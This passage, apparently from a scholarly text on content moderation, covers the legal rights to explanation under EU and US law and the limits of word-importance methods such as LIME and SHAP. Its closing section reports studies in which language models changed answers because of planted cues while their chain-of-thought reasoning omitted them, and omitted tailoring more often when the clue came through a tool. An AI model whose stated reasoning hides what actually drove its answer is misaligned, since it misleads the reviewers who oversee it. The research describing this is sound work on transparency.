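When Article 22 applies, Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) interprets this phrase. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information it provided suggested that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

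The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The agency could not meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. But it also could not refuse to explain the calculation because it was complex. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result.

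The suggested method is a counterfactual, such as swapping "immigrants" for "artists" in the toy model. A platform could tell the user that the post would have stayed up with this one change. That explanation is short, true and easy to understand, but it also shows the user how to get around the filter.

The words "actually applied" mean that the CJEU requires an explanation to be faithful as well as understandable. An explanation that sounds reasonable would not meet this standard if the system had worked differently. A credit agency that uses a formula with a few inputs can meet it. A platform that uses a deep network may be able to test what happens when it changes a word, but it cannot give a short and complete account of how the network combined all the words. The ruling does not specify how closely an explanation must approximate what the system did, or how a court should test the approximation.

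As a check, an expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value it gave to each factor, and a list of scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The CJEU did not make these disclosures a general requirement. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot bar access in every case that involves a trade secret.

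Courts have applied similar principles to platforms. The Amsterdam District Court ordered X to give Mekić information that would help him contest the restriction, such as the factors the system used, but said he was not entitled to the algorithm itself. It set a penalty of €4,000 for each day X failed to comply. X then released notes from Guano, its internal record of actions on accounts, but blacked out large parts.

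In April 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the notes in full and checked X's objections section by section. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the court largely rejected them because X could name only general risks. X could still withhold its employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, since the times might help people who run bots. Such notes can show a user which labels the system attached to an account and when, but not necessarily why the model assigned them.

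BDK Advokati reports that a court in Ghent has also ruled against Meta for not disclosing that it had made an automated decision, or the logic behind it. These rulings make it harder for platforms to use secrecy as a reason not to explain their decisions, but they cannot make an opaque model explainable.

### Why the AI Act mostly does not reach moderation

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the most detailed description of an overseer's task. Article 14 requires companies that build "high-risk" AI systems to design them for effective human oversight. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable overseers to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. It must also enable them to disregard or reverse the output, stop the system, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 adds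 that organisations using such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

A moderator who met this description would know much more about a classifier than the screen in Coop shows. But the Act's high-risk category mainly covers safety components of regulated products and systems with listed uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and migration. Content moderation is not on the list, so a model that removes Facebook posts normally falls outside Article 14, however many people it affects. Article 14 could apply to a system that decides whether a company like Uber ends its working relationship with a driver, because the list includes employment.

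Article 86 has a similar limit. It gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. But this right applies only to most of the listed high-risk uses, and only where other EU law does not already provide it.

Article 14's duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, the *National Law Review* reported that month. The delay makes little direct difference to moderators because the duties never covered most of their systems.

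In *Content Moderation by AI Systems*, Fischman-Afori compares the AI Act to product liability law and contrasts it with the DSA's attention to fair procedure. The comparison doesn't fit Article 86, which gives individuals a right, but it helps explain Article 14, which regulates how a company designs a product. A user who has lost an account, however, wants somebody to reconsider the decision. Fischman-Afori thinks platforms should give users understandable reasons, a review by a person with real discretion, and a chance to be heard.

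### The United States

American federal law has no general equivalent of Articles 17 and 20 of the DSA. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects platforms from most liability for what their users post and for good-faith decisions to remove objectionable material. In copyright cases, however, platforms must remove material after a valid complaint if they want protection from liability under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The user can contest the claim with a counter-notice, but this procedure gives no right to human review of an algorithm.

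Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that required large platforms to explain removals to users, and the Texas law also required an appeal process. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent challenges to both laws back to the lower courts. It indicated that platforms exercise free speech rights when they choose what to show in their main feeds, and that courts should ask whether having to explain every removal would burden those rights too heavily. The duty to explain removals, which EU law imposes to protect users' speech, may therefore conflict with platforms' free speech rights in the United States.

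### How much a reviewer has to understand

The EU texts require "human intervention" and "appropriately qualified staff" but don't specify how much a moderator must know about the model. Staff might be qualified if they speak the user's language and know the policy, or they might also need to know the classifier's common mistakes. Griffin and Stallman want qualified staff to be able to refine the system as well as understand its flags. That is a reasonable aim for experts who study samples, but Article 20 doesn't explicitly require it.

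European data protection authorities give a little more detail in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions. They say the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Competence could include understanding the model, but it could also mean being able to judge the case without it.

For "immigrants are parasites", the relevant data are probably the post, its context and the rule, so a fresh review would meet this standard. A moderator who reviews the account with the dog pictures but sees only the pictures does not meet it. The guidelines do not settle whether a moderator who sees all 2,000 signals but cannot judge what they mean would meet it.

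EU law also gives the right to an explanation to the user, not to the reviewer. If a platform bans an account automatically and Article 22 applies, the user can demand to know the procedure the platform actually applied. Article 22 may no longer apply if a person with enough authority and information takes part in the decision. Metikoš (2023) describes a debate among legal scholars over whether the right to an explanation covers every automated decision or only those under Article 22. On the narrower view, a platform that adds a reviewer could owe the user less information about the model, even if the reviewer understands the model no better than the user does.

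## What the mathematics of word-importance scores can and cannot guarantee

A platform that wants to explain a score of 0.92 to a user or its own reviewers will probably use feature attribution, because a number for each word is short enough to fit beside the post. The best-known methods also come with mathematical proofs, but these guarantee less than a reviewer might expect, especially about how the classifier would treat other posts.

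### Fitting a simple model around one post

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME. It needs no access to the network's weights, because it only sends texts to the classifier and records the scores. For a written post it works in four steps:

1. Represent the post as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each word that is present and a 0 for each word that is missing.
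2. Delete words at random to make many altered versions, and get the classifier's score for each.
3. Give each version a weight of exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is its distance from the original post and *σ* sets how fast the weight falls. Versions close to the original count most.
4. Find the simple sum, with one number per word and at most *K* words, that best matches the classifier's scores on the weighted versions.

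The numbers in that sum are the explanation, and they can reveal a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of test posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost always in the atheism group. A developer who sees this knows not to trust the 94% accuracy figure.

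Ribeiro and colleagues also note that if the classifier's scores do not behave like a simple sum even for texts similar to the post, there may be no simple sum that describes them faithfully. The software can measure and report the mismatch, but a reviewer who gets only the highlighted words won't know how large it is.

### Averaging over orderings

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the words are the team members and the classifier's score is the winnings.

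Take "immigrants are parasites" again, and ignore "are" to keep the sums short. Suppose two deep networks, Model A and Model B, give these scores:

| Words in the post | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "immigrants" only | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| "parasites" only | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A word's Shapley value is the average change it makes to Model A's score when the words are added to an empty post one at a time, in each possible order. Adding "immigrants" first raises the score from 0.02 to 0.10, a gain of 0.08. Adding it second, after "parasites", raises the score from 0.30 to 0.92, a gain of 0.62. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.35. "Parasites" adds 0.28 when it comes first and 0.82 when it comes second, so its value is 0.55. The two values sum to 0.90, which is the whole rise from 0.02 to 0.92.

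For a post with *n* words, the value of word *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(S ∪ {i}) − *v*(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, including the empty set. |S| is the number of words in S, and *v*(S) is the score when only those words are present. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the words in S come before word *i*. In a two-word post, this share is always one half. The second bracket is what word *i* adds to the score when the words in S are already present. A post of 20 words has about 2.4 billion billion orderings, so software has to estimate the average from a sample.

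In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted this idea to machine learning under the name SHAP. They proved that among methods that explain a score as a sum of one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the numbers add up to the score, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present. These properties ensure that the method divides the score consistently, but not that anyone can work backwards from the numbers to the model.

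Gradient methods use the network's internal calculations instead of deleting words. For each number that represents a word inside the network, they compute the slope of the score, which is how fast the score would rise if that number rose slightly. This is quick, but the slope can be zero for an input that matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, although the input produced the entire output. The paper's remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline (for text, perhaps a list of zeros) to the actual input, then multiplies by the distance travelled. The results again add up to the change in score.

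### Two classifiers behind one explanation

With Model B, "immigrants" raises the score by 0.35 whether it is added first or second, and "parasites" raises it by 0.55 in either order. The Shapley values are therefore 0.35 and 0.55, the same as for Model A. A reviewer who sees the post, the score of 0.92 and the two word values cannot tell which model produced them.

Model A reacts mainly to the combination of a group and an insult. It gives the mere mention of immigrants a score of only 0.10, while Model B gives it 0.37. Both scores are below a removal threshold of 0.8, but a harmless post about immigrants starts much closer to removal with Model B.

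More such pairs are easy to build. If both single-word scores rise by the same amount, each word gains that amount when it comes first and loses it when it comes second, so the average stays the same. With these numbers, "immigrants" alone could score anything from 0 to 0.80 without changing the explanation. Longer posts leave even more scores undetermined. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out that *d* Shapley values give *d* equations for 2^*d* − 1 unknowns. For a post of ten words, that is 10 equations and 1,023 unknowns.

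Removing the word "immigrants" would lower Model B's score by 0.35, to 0.57, but it would lower Model A's by 0.62, to 0.30. A reviewer who reads the word's importance score of 0.35 as the effect of removing it would therefore be wrong about Model A. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the confusion between dividing up a score and predicting the effect of a change as a major source of misinterpretation when the stakes are high.

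One remedy is to report scores for combinations of words as well as single words. For Model A, the breakdown would be 0.08 for "immigrants", 0.28 for "parasites" and a further 0.54 for having both. For Model B it would be 0.35, 0.55 and 0, so the reviewer could tell the models apart. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) explains that individual Shapley values cannot show such synergies, while a breakdown that includes every combination reproduces the model's scores exactly. But a 20-word post has 190 pairs of words and over a million combinations in all. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) shows how to estimate the combinations from a limited number of model runs, and uses 2,048 runs to explain how one model matches a picture with a text. This could help with memes, in which a picture and caption that are harmless separately can be abusive together,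 though a moderator with 18 seconds could look at only the few largest combinations.

Both models correctly flag "immigrants are parasites". The explanation fails when someone uses it to predict whether the classifier will flag the next post about immigrants.

### A general impossibility result

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much broader version of this failure, covering every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's score and its average score on some baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's number depends only on that feature's function. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

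Suppose an analyst uses only the attribution to judge whether a model reacts to small changes in a feature. Let *p* be the analyst's worst-case chance of spotting a reaction among models that react, and *q* the worst-case chance of correctly finding no reaction among models that don't. The theorem is that *q* ≤ 1 − *p*. If the analyst is guaranteed an 80% chance of spotting a reaction, the guaranteed chance of correctly finding none is at most 20%. Ignoring the explanation and answering "it reacts" at random 80% of the time would do as well. The same limit applies to telling whether the model's score rises or falls as the feature increases.

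The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around its current value and that part of the baseline lies outside the range that interests the analyst. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with functions made of straight segments elsewhere, which is true of ordinary neural networks. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes its behaviour far away, close to the baseline, to give the attribution any chosen value.

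The theorem applies more directly to the numbers that represent a word inside a network than to deleting the word, because a word that is either present or absent does not vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues say that their proof would extend to features with more than a few separate values, but a word's presence has only two. For deletion, Models A and B are already a counterexample.

This is also a worst-case result. Training might produce better-behaved networks, which could make attributions more informative in practice, but Bilodeau and colleagues offer some evidence against relying on that. They prove that, for one family of simple curves, the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and half of randomly chosen models. In their experiments with trained networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients mostly performed near chance.

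The theorem does not cover LIME or plain gradients. Plain gradients show how a model reacts to sufficiently small changes, but a tiny change to a number inside the network usually matches no edit that a user could make to a post. The theorem also leaves open the more practical option of testing the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a model reacts to any of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark. The test would detect over 90% of reactions and raise no false alarms, if the model's output cannot change too abruptly.

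An analyst can tell the two classifiers here apart with a single run, by submitting the word "immigrants" and seeing whether the score is 0.10 or 0.37. A review console could let people edit a post and see the new score, which would answer questions such as "would this stay up if it said *artists*?" without any attribution. An attribution may still help by suggesting which word to test.

### When an explanation carries information

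Günther and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They begin with all the models that could have given this post this score, then ask whether the explanation narrows them down. They call an explanation informative if the remaining models are less able as a group to fit random labels, a standard measure of a group's complexity. By this test, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP values are uninformative if it could be a decision tree of any depth. Both become informative when the model is known to be simple enough. For gradients, this means that the model's slopes are limited and change slowly. For SHAP values, it means that the model is a shallow tree.

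Günther and colleagues answer the objection that an explanation of a single decision should not have to reveal anything about other decisions. They argue that the methods work by probing the model on other inputs, and that nobody can judge an explanation method if every explanation stands alone. The objection has some force for a moderator who only has to rule on one post, but that moderator can do without the attribution. An analyst looking for a fault that affects many posts needs information about other posts.

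Adding a guarantee about the region around an input can also make an explanation informative. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers state where an explanation holds and where it doesn't. In one example, a loan applicant learns that savings above 100 Deutschmarks would change the decision, but only if the applicant does not open a checking account. In another, a plot of SHAP values for a group of heart patients seems to show that risk rises with age, yet changing only the age of one of those patients lowers the predicted risk. The explanation card shows the range of such changes, so a doctor can see when the plot is misleading.

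The cards are for data in columns, such as age and savings, where a region like "applicants under 26 with no checking account" is clear. It would be harder to write a card for a post, because it is not clear which posts are neighbours of "immigrants are parasites". "Immigrants are not parasites" differs by one word but has the opposite meaning, while an insult with the same meaning may share no words with the original. A platform could instead publish the scores for a fixed set of variations, such as versions that name another group, negate the sentence or quote it, which would give reviewers a rough idea of where an explanation stops applying.

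### Why methods disagree about the same post

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. Explanations can conflict without anyone having made a mistake, because the methods measure different things.

LIME and SHAP disagree about Model A, for example. Suppose LIME gives a weight of 1 to the full post, 0.5 to each version with one of the two words missing and 0.1 to the empty version (invented weights). The best-fitting sum then gives "immigrants" 0.51 and "parasites" 0.71, compared with Shapley values of 0.35 and 0.55. LIME's sum fits the full post fairly well but gives the empty post an impossible score of −0.34, an error that hardly affects the fit because the empty post has so little weight. Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make LIME's procedure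 return Shapley values, but LIME does not normally use them. The two methods would agree for Model B because its scores are a simple sum.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can also give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1 because it limits the output. Shapley values split the credit equally because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

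No simple method can avoid this entirely. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves a "no free lunch" theorem showing that if no simple model matches the classifier everywhere, a simple explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood of the post will fit badly in another.

The choice of baseline, which is what the software puts in place of a removed word, can change a word's Shapley value. The earlier calculation for Model A left a gap. Suppose the software instead replaces "immigrants" with "artists" and "parasites" with "neighbours", and Model A scores "artists are neighbours" 0.02, "immigrants are neighbours" 0.04 and "artists are parasites" 0.60. The Shapley value of "immigrants" then falls from 0.35 to 0.17 and that of "parasites" rises from 0.55 to 0.73, although the post, the model and the formula are the same. For a rule that protects immigrants but not artists, comparing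 "immigrants" with "artists" is probably more useful than comparing it with a gap, but a reviewer who sees only a coloured word cannot know which comparison the software made.

Software can also fill the gaps with words drawn from real posts, commonly in one of two ways. It can choose replacements without regard to the remaining words, which produces odd sentences that were absent from the network's training data. Or it can choose only replacements that tend to occur with the remaining words, which can give credit to a word the model ignores. Suppose two words always appear together, in half of all posts, and the model gives a score of 1 if a post contains the second word and 0 otherwise. Knowing that a post contains the first word is enough to raise the expected score from 0.5 to 1, so each word gets a Shapley value of 0.25, even though the model ignores the first. The Shapley formula doesn't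 specify how to replace missing words, and Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) conclude in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the resulting differences make the uniqueness result meaningless in practice.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares different types of model, such as decision trees and linear models, and finds that their explanations often cite different features even when their predictions agree. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features overlap heavily, no ranking of them can be faithful, complete and stable across equally good models. If two insults nearly always occur together, one network may learn to rely on the first and another on the second. A platform that retrains its classifier every month might then give users different reasons for the same ruling, each faithful to that month's model.

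### Rudin's case for models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Duke University computer scientist Rudin (2018) argues against trying to repair such explanations. When a decision can seriously harm someone, Rudin wants organisations to use models that people can read instead.

Rudin argues that a simpler explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it. If the explanation is right 90% of the time, the person relying on it does not know whether their own case is in the other 10%. An explanation can also predict the model's output well while using different features. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended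 on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Rudin also shows heat maps that highlight almost the same pixels as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute". These maps show which pixels the network used but not how it used them.

Rudin also disputes that black boxes are more accurate, which is the main reason for accepting them. COMPAS uses over 130 inputs, but three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about equally well in data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin suspects that this is common, because when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations to report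 how well readable models perform.

Rudin makes the claim about accuracy mainly for data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests, and a post has no such columns. The toy model with a fixed weight for each word is about as readable as a model can be, but it cannot account for the way "it's nonsense to say that" reverses what follows. Engineers could add rules for negation, quotation, irony and reclaimed slurs, but the list would soon be too long for anyone to follow.

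Losing accuracy also harms users. In the earlier invented figures, the classifier with 20 wrong flags and no reviewers made fewer errors than the one with 100 wrong flags and the best reviewers. If a readable model were that much less accurate, users would be better off with the black box. Rudin's proposed rule would allow using the black box in that case, since the rule applies only when the readable model performs equally well.

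For images, Rudin's answer is a network whose steps people can see. To identify a bird, it compares parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical head or throat, and adds up the similarities. The network calculates its answer from these similarities, and Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. A platform could use the same design to show a reviewer which past removals an image resembled. The reviewer could reject an obviously poor comparison, but a deep network would still calculate the similarity, and the reviewer might not see what the two images were supposed to have in common. Models that fill the slots of a hate-speech rule have the same weakness.

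Work on language has begun to follow Rudin's approach. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces the weakness of post-hoc methods to ordinary training, which rewards good predictions but does not tie them to quantities people can understand. A post-hoc method may still succeed, but the training does not guarantee it. The paper also raises the problem that, if many equally good models exist, even a faithful explanation can be arbitrary, because another model would have reached the same ruling for another reason. This affects Rudin's argument too, because being able to read a model's reasons does not establish that they were the only reasonable ones.

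Rudin's argument is much stronger for the account that posted only dog pictures. Simple models often do well on data such as shared devices and login times, so a platform could build a short points system from those signals and compare its error rate with the network's. Fraudsters would learn the rules if they were public, but a platform can show a readable model to its reviewers and keep it secret from everyone else. Rudin's own answer is that people who game a well-designed score have to improve what it measures, as when someone raises a credit score by becoming more creditworthy. That does not work for fraud, because a fraudster can buy 40 separate phones to avoid sharing devices without becoming any more honest.

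## Technical tests of whether explanations report what the model did

A platform that keeps a deep network can at least test the network's explanations before showing them to reviewers. The usual test is to change the network or the post and check whether the explanation and the score respond as they should. These tests measure whether an explanation is faithful to the network, not whether it helps a moderator spot wrong flags.

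### Scrambling the network

If an explanation describes what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on saliency maps, which are feature attributions that colour the most important parts of an image. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. They also shuffled the labels on the training images, trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared those networks' maps with maps from networks trained on the correct labels.

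Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative slopes as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. The method would have outlined a bird even for a network that had learned nothing, so the outline doesn't show why a trained network chose the label "bird", however convincing it looks.

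Scrambling the weights changed which pixels Integrated Gradients marked as counting for or against the label. But the shape of the bird was still visible, because the method multiplies its slopes by the image. An analyst who looked only at the bright areas could easily have mistaken the scrambled network's map for a real explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that these results depend on the task. When a picture contains only one object, a map has little else to highlight. The paper instead used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test, because its maps highlighted whichever object the network had to name. So the 2018 failure does not make the method useless for every task. But a photograph that a nudity classifier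 flags often has one obvious subject, which is closer to the setting where the method failed. A platform should therefore run the test on its own images.

A saliency map passes this test if it changes when the network's weights change, but that shows only that the map depends on the network in some way. It may still highlight the wrong parts of the input.

### Deleting the highlighted words

To find out whether an explanation highlights the right words, researchers delete them and run the classifier again. If those words produced the score, it should fall. Researchers call the size of the fall comprehensiveness. They also run the classifier on the highlighted words alone and call that fall sufficiency. If *m* is the classifier's score, *x* the post and *r* the highlighted words, then

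comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*)

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are both good. Low sufficiency, despite its name, means the highlighted words were enough to produce most of the score.

Suppose an explanation of "immigrants are parasites" highlights only "parasites". Model A, one of the two invented networks with identical Shapley values, scored the full post 0.92, the post without "parasites" 0.10, and "parasites" alone 0.30. Removing the highlighted word lowers the score by 0.82, so the explanation's comprehensiveness is very good. Keeping only that word lowers the score by 0.62, so its sufficiency is poor, because Model A gives a high score only when both the group and the insult are present. For Model B, the drops are 0.55 and 0.35. The deletion tests therefore give different results for the two models. A court that wanted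 to check whether an explanation describes the procedure a platform "actually applied" could ask for the explanation's comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, ran such tests on hate speech classifiers. They paid online workers to label about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab as hateful, offensive or normal, and to highlight the words that justified a hateful or offensive label. The workers highlighted about 5 of the 23 words in an average post. Mathew and colleagues then trained several classifiers and took the five words that each explanation ranked highest. They measured how well the explanations matched the human highlights (plausibility) and how the classifiers' predictions changed when the five words were deleted (faithfulness).

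Some of the explanations came from LIME and others from attention, the weights that a network gives to different words when it combines them. The table shows 4 of the 10 combinations tested. In the column for human highlights, 1 would be a perfect match.

| Classifier and explanation | Accuracy | Match with human highlights | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
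| Older network trained on the highlights, attention | 62.9% | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT, LIME | 69.0% | 0.747 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT trained on the highlights, attention | 69.8% | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT trained on the highlights, LIME | 69.8% | 0.722 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

The older network's explanations matched people's choices most closely but had the second-lowest comprehensiveness of the ten. BERT with LIME, after training on the highlights, had the most comprehensive explanations, but they matched people's choices less closely. A platform that asked moderators which explanations looked right could easily have chosen one of the less faithful methods.

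Researchers have since tried to train networks to rely on the same words as people. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a network that is penalized in training when its attention differs from the human highlights. As the penalty increased, one measure of overlap rose from 0.019 to 0.572. At the penalty the researchers chose for their main results, comprehensiveness was 0.417, below the 0.500 that LIME had achieved five years earlier. Training attention to match the human highlights evidently does not stop the rest of the network from using other words.

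Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, retrained several networks of this kind and compared them under the same rules. No design did best on every measure. On the HateXplain posts, the penalty-trained design had better sufficiency than a rival when the testers removed words completely, but worse sufficiency when they only weakened each word according to its attention. So which network looks more faithful can depend on how the tester removes a word, just as a Shapley value can depend on what replaces it. Explanations that do well on comprehensiveness also tend to do well on sufficiency. Muscato and colleagues describe this as a trade-off because one score tends to rise as the other falls, but a low sufficiency score is good.

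The human highlights are also an unreliable standard. Muscato and colleagues report an average overlap of only 0.35 between different people's highlights on the English posts, where 1 would mean they chose exactly the same words. An explanation that matches the human highlights therefore often matches only one person's.

Deletion also has weaknesses. It leaves fragments such as "immigrants are", which are as unlike the network's training data as the odd sentences behind some Shapley values. It can also miss a cause when several inputs carry the same information. For the account with the dog pictures, removing the shared-phone signal might not change the score, because the login times reveal the same link to banned accounts. A reviewer might then wrongly conclude that the phone played no part.

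An explanation can do well on these tests and still be poor at exposing bias. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) compares explanation methods for hate-speech classifiers on comments with words about race. It finds no clear link between a method's deletion scores and its ability to reveal that a classifier relied on those words. Some versions of the methods had better deletion scores but were consistently worse at finding bias. One reason is that deletion tests evaluate the scores an explanation gives to all the words in a post, while an analyst looking for bias cares about only a few.

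All of this assumes an honest developer, because people can deliberately build models whose explanations look better than their behaviour.

### Cues that the model does not mention

When an LLM writes out its reasoning before its answer, researchers call the text a chain of thought. They often test it by planting a cause and checking whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
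2. Ask again, with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the answer that the cue suggests.
4. Count how often the reasoning mentions the cue.

For example, suppose an LLM allows a post, then rules it a violation once the prompt mentions that three users have reported it. If its explanation mentions only the post's wording, a reviewer will probably think the LLM and the users reached the same view independently.

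Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that models followed experts' suggestions and patterns in the order of the answers without mentioning either. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried six types of cue on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before they answer. When a cue changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains that left out the cue were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long and careful argument does not show that a chain is faithful.

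Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and the same six types of cue. The share of chains that acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by type of cue. Models swayed by a user's opinion, for instance, acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time.

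Small differences between these rates mean little because the rates depend on how cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The gap between the reasoning and the final answer is much larger. By a simple keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the cue, compared with 28.6% of the answers that followed. A platform that shows reviewers only the LLM's final explanation to save them time may be hiding the part most likely to reveal what influenced the answer.

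The problem also arises without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds that models sometimes argue for the same answer to two ordinary questions that require opposite answers. An LLM might similarly answer yes to both "Does this post break the rule?" and "Is this post allowed?", and give a sensible explanation each time. Reasoning models did better but still made this kind of error.

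More recent work comes closer to how a moderation LLM would receive its information. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models by giving them clues about a user's preferences, such as the user's politics. One scenario concerned a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The clue appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. It was either a direct summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

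Gema and colleagues counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is stricter than checking whether it mentioned the clue. For all 15 models, the decision appeared in the reasoning less often when the clue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when the model had to infer the clue. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. A moderation LLM that looks up an account's strikes or past posts also gets them through a tool, so its reasons may be least complete about the account's history. The experiment did not involve moderation, so this would need a direct test.

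### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think that these experiments set too strict a standard. A network combines more influences than any paragraph can list, so a chain of thought that omits the cue may be incomplete without being false. In their own version of the experiment, the models left out the cue in at least 80% of cases. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced each of these chains with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. So the reasoning had often helped to produce the answer even though it never mentioned the cue.

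They also sampled many chains of thought for each question. If a model omits a cue only for brevity, it should mention the cue in some samples. For the professor's opinion, one model had about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 samples, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the cue was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra samples hardly raised the chance of a mention. Brevity therefore seems to explain some omissions of the professor's opinion, but few omissions of the other cues.

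The distinction matters more to a researcher who wants to know whether the reasoning affects the ruling than to a moderator, who reads one explanation and not sixteen. If the LLM changed its ruling because of three user reports, an explanation that omits them will mislead the moderator about how much independent support the ruling has, even if the rest is accurate.

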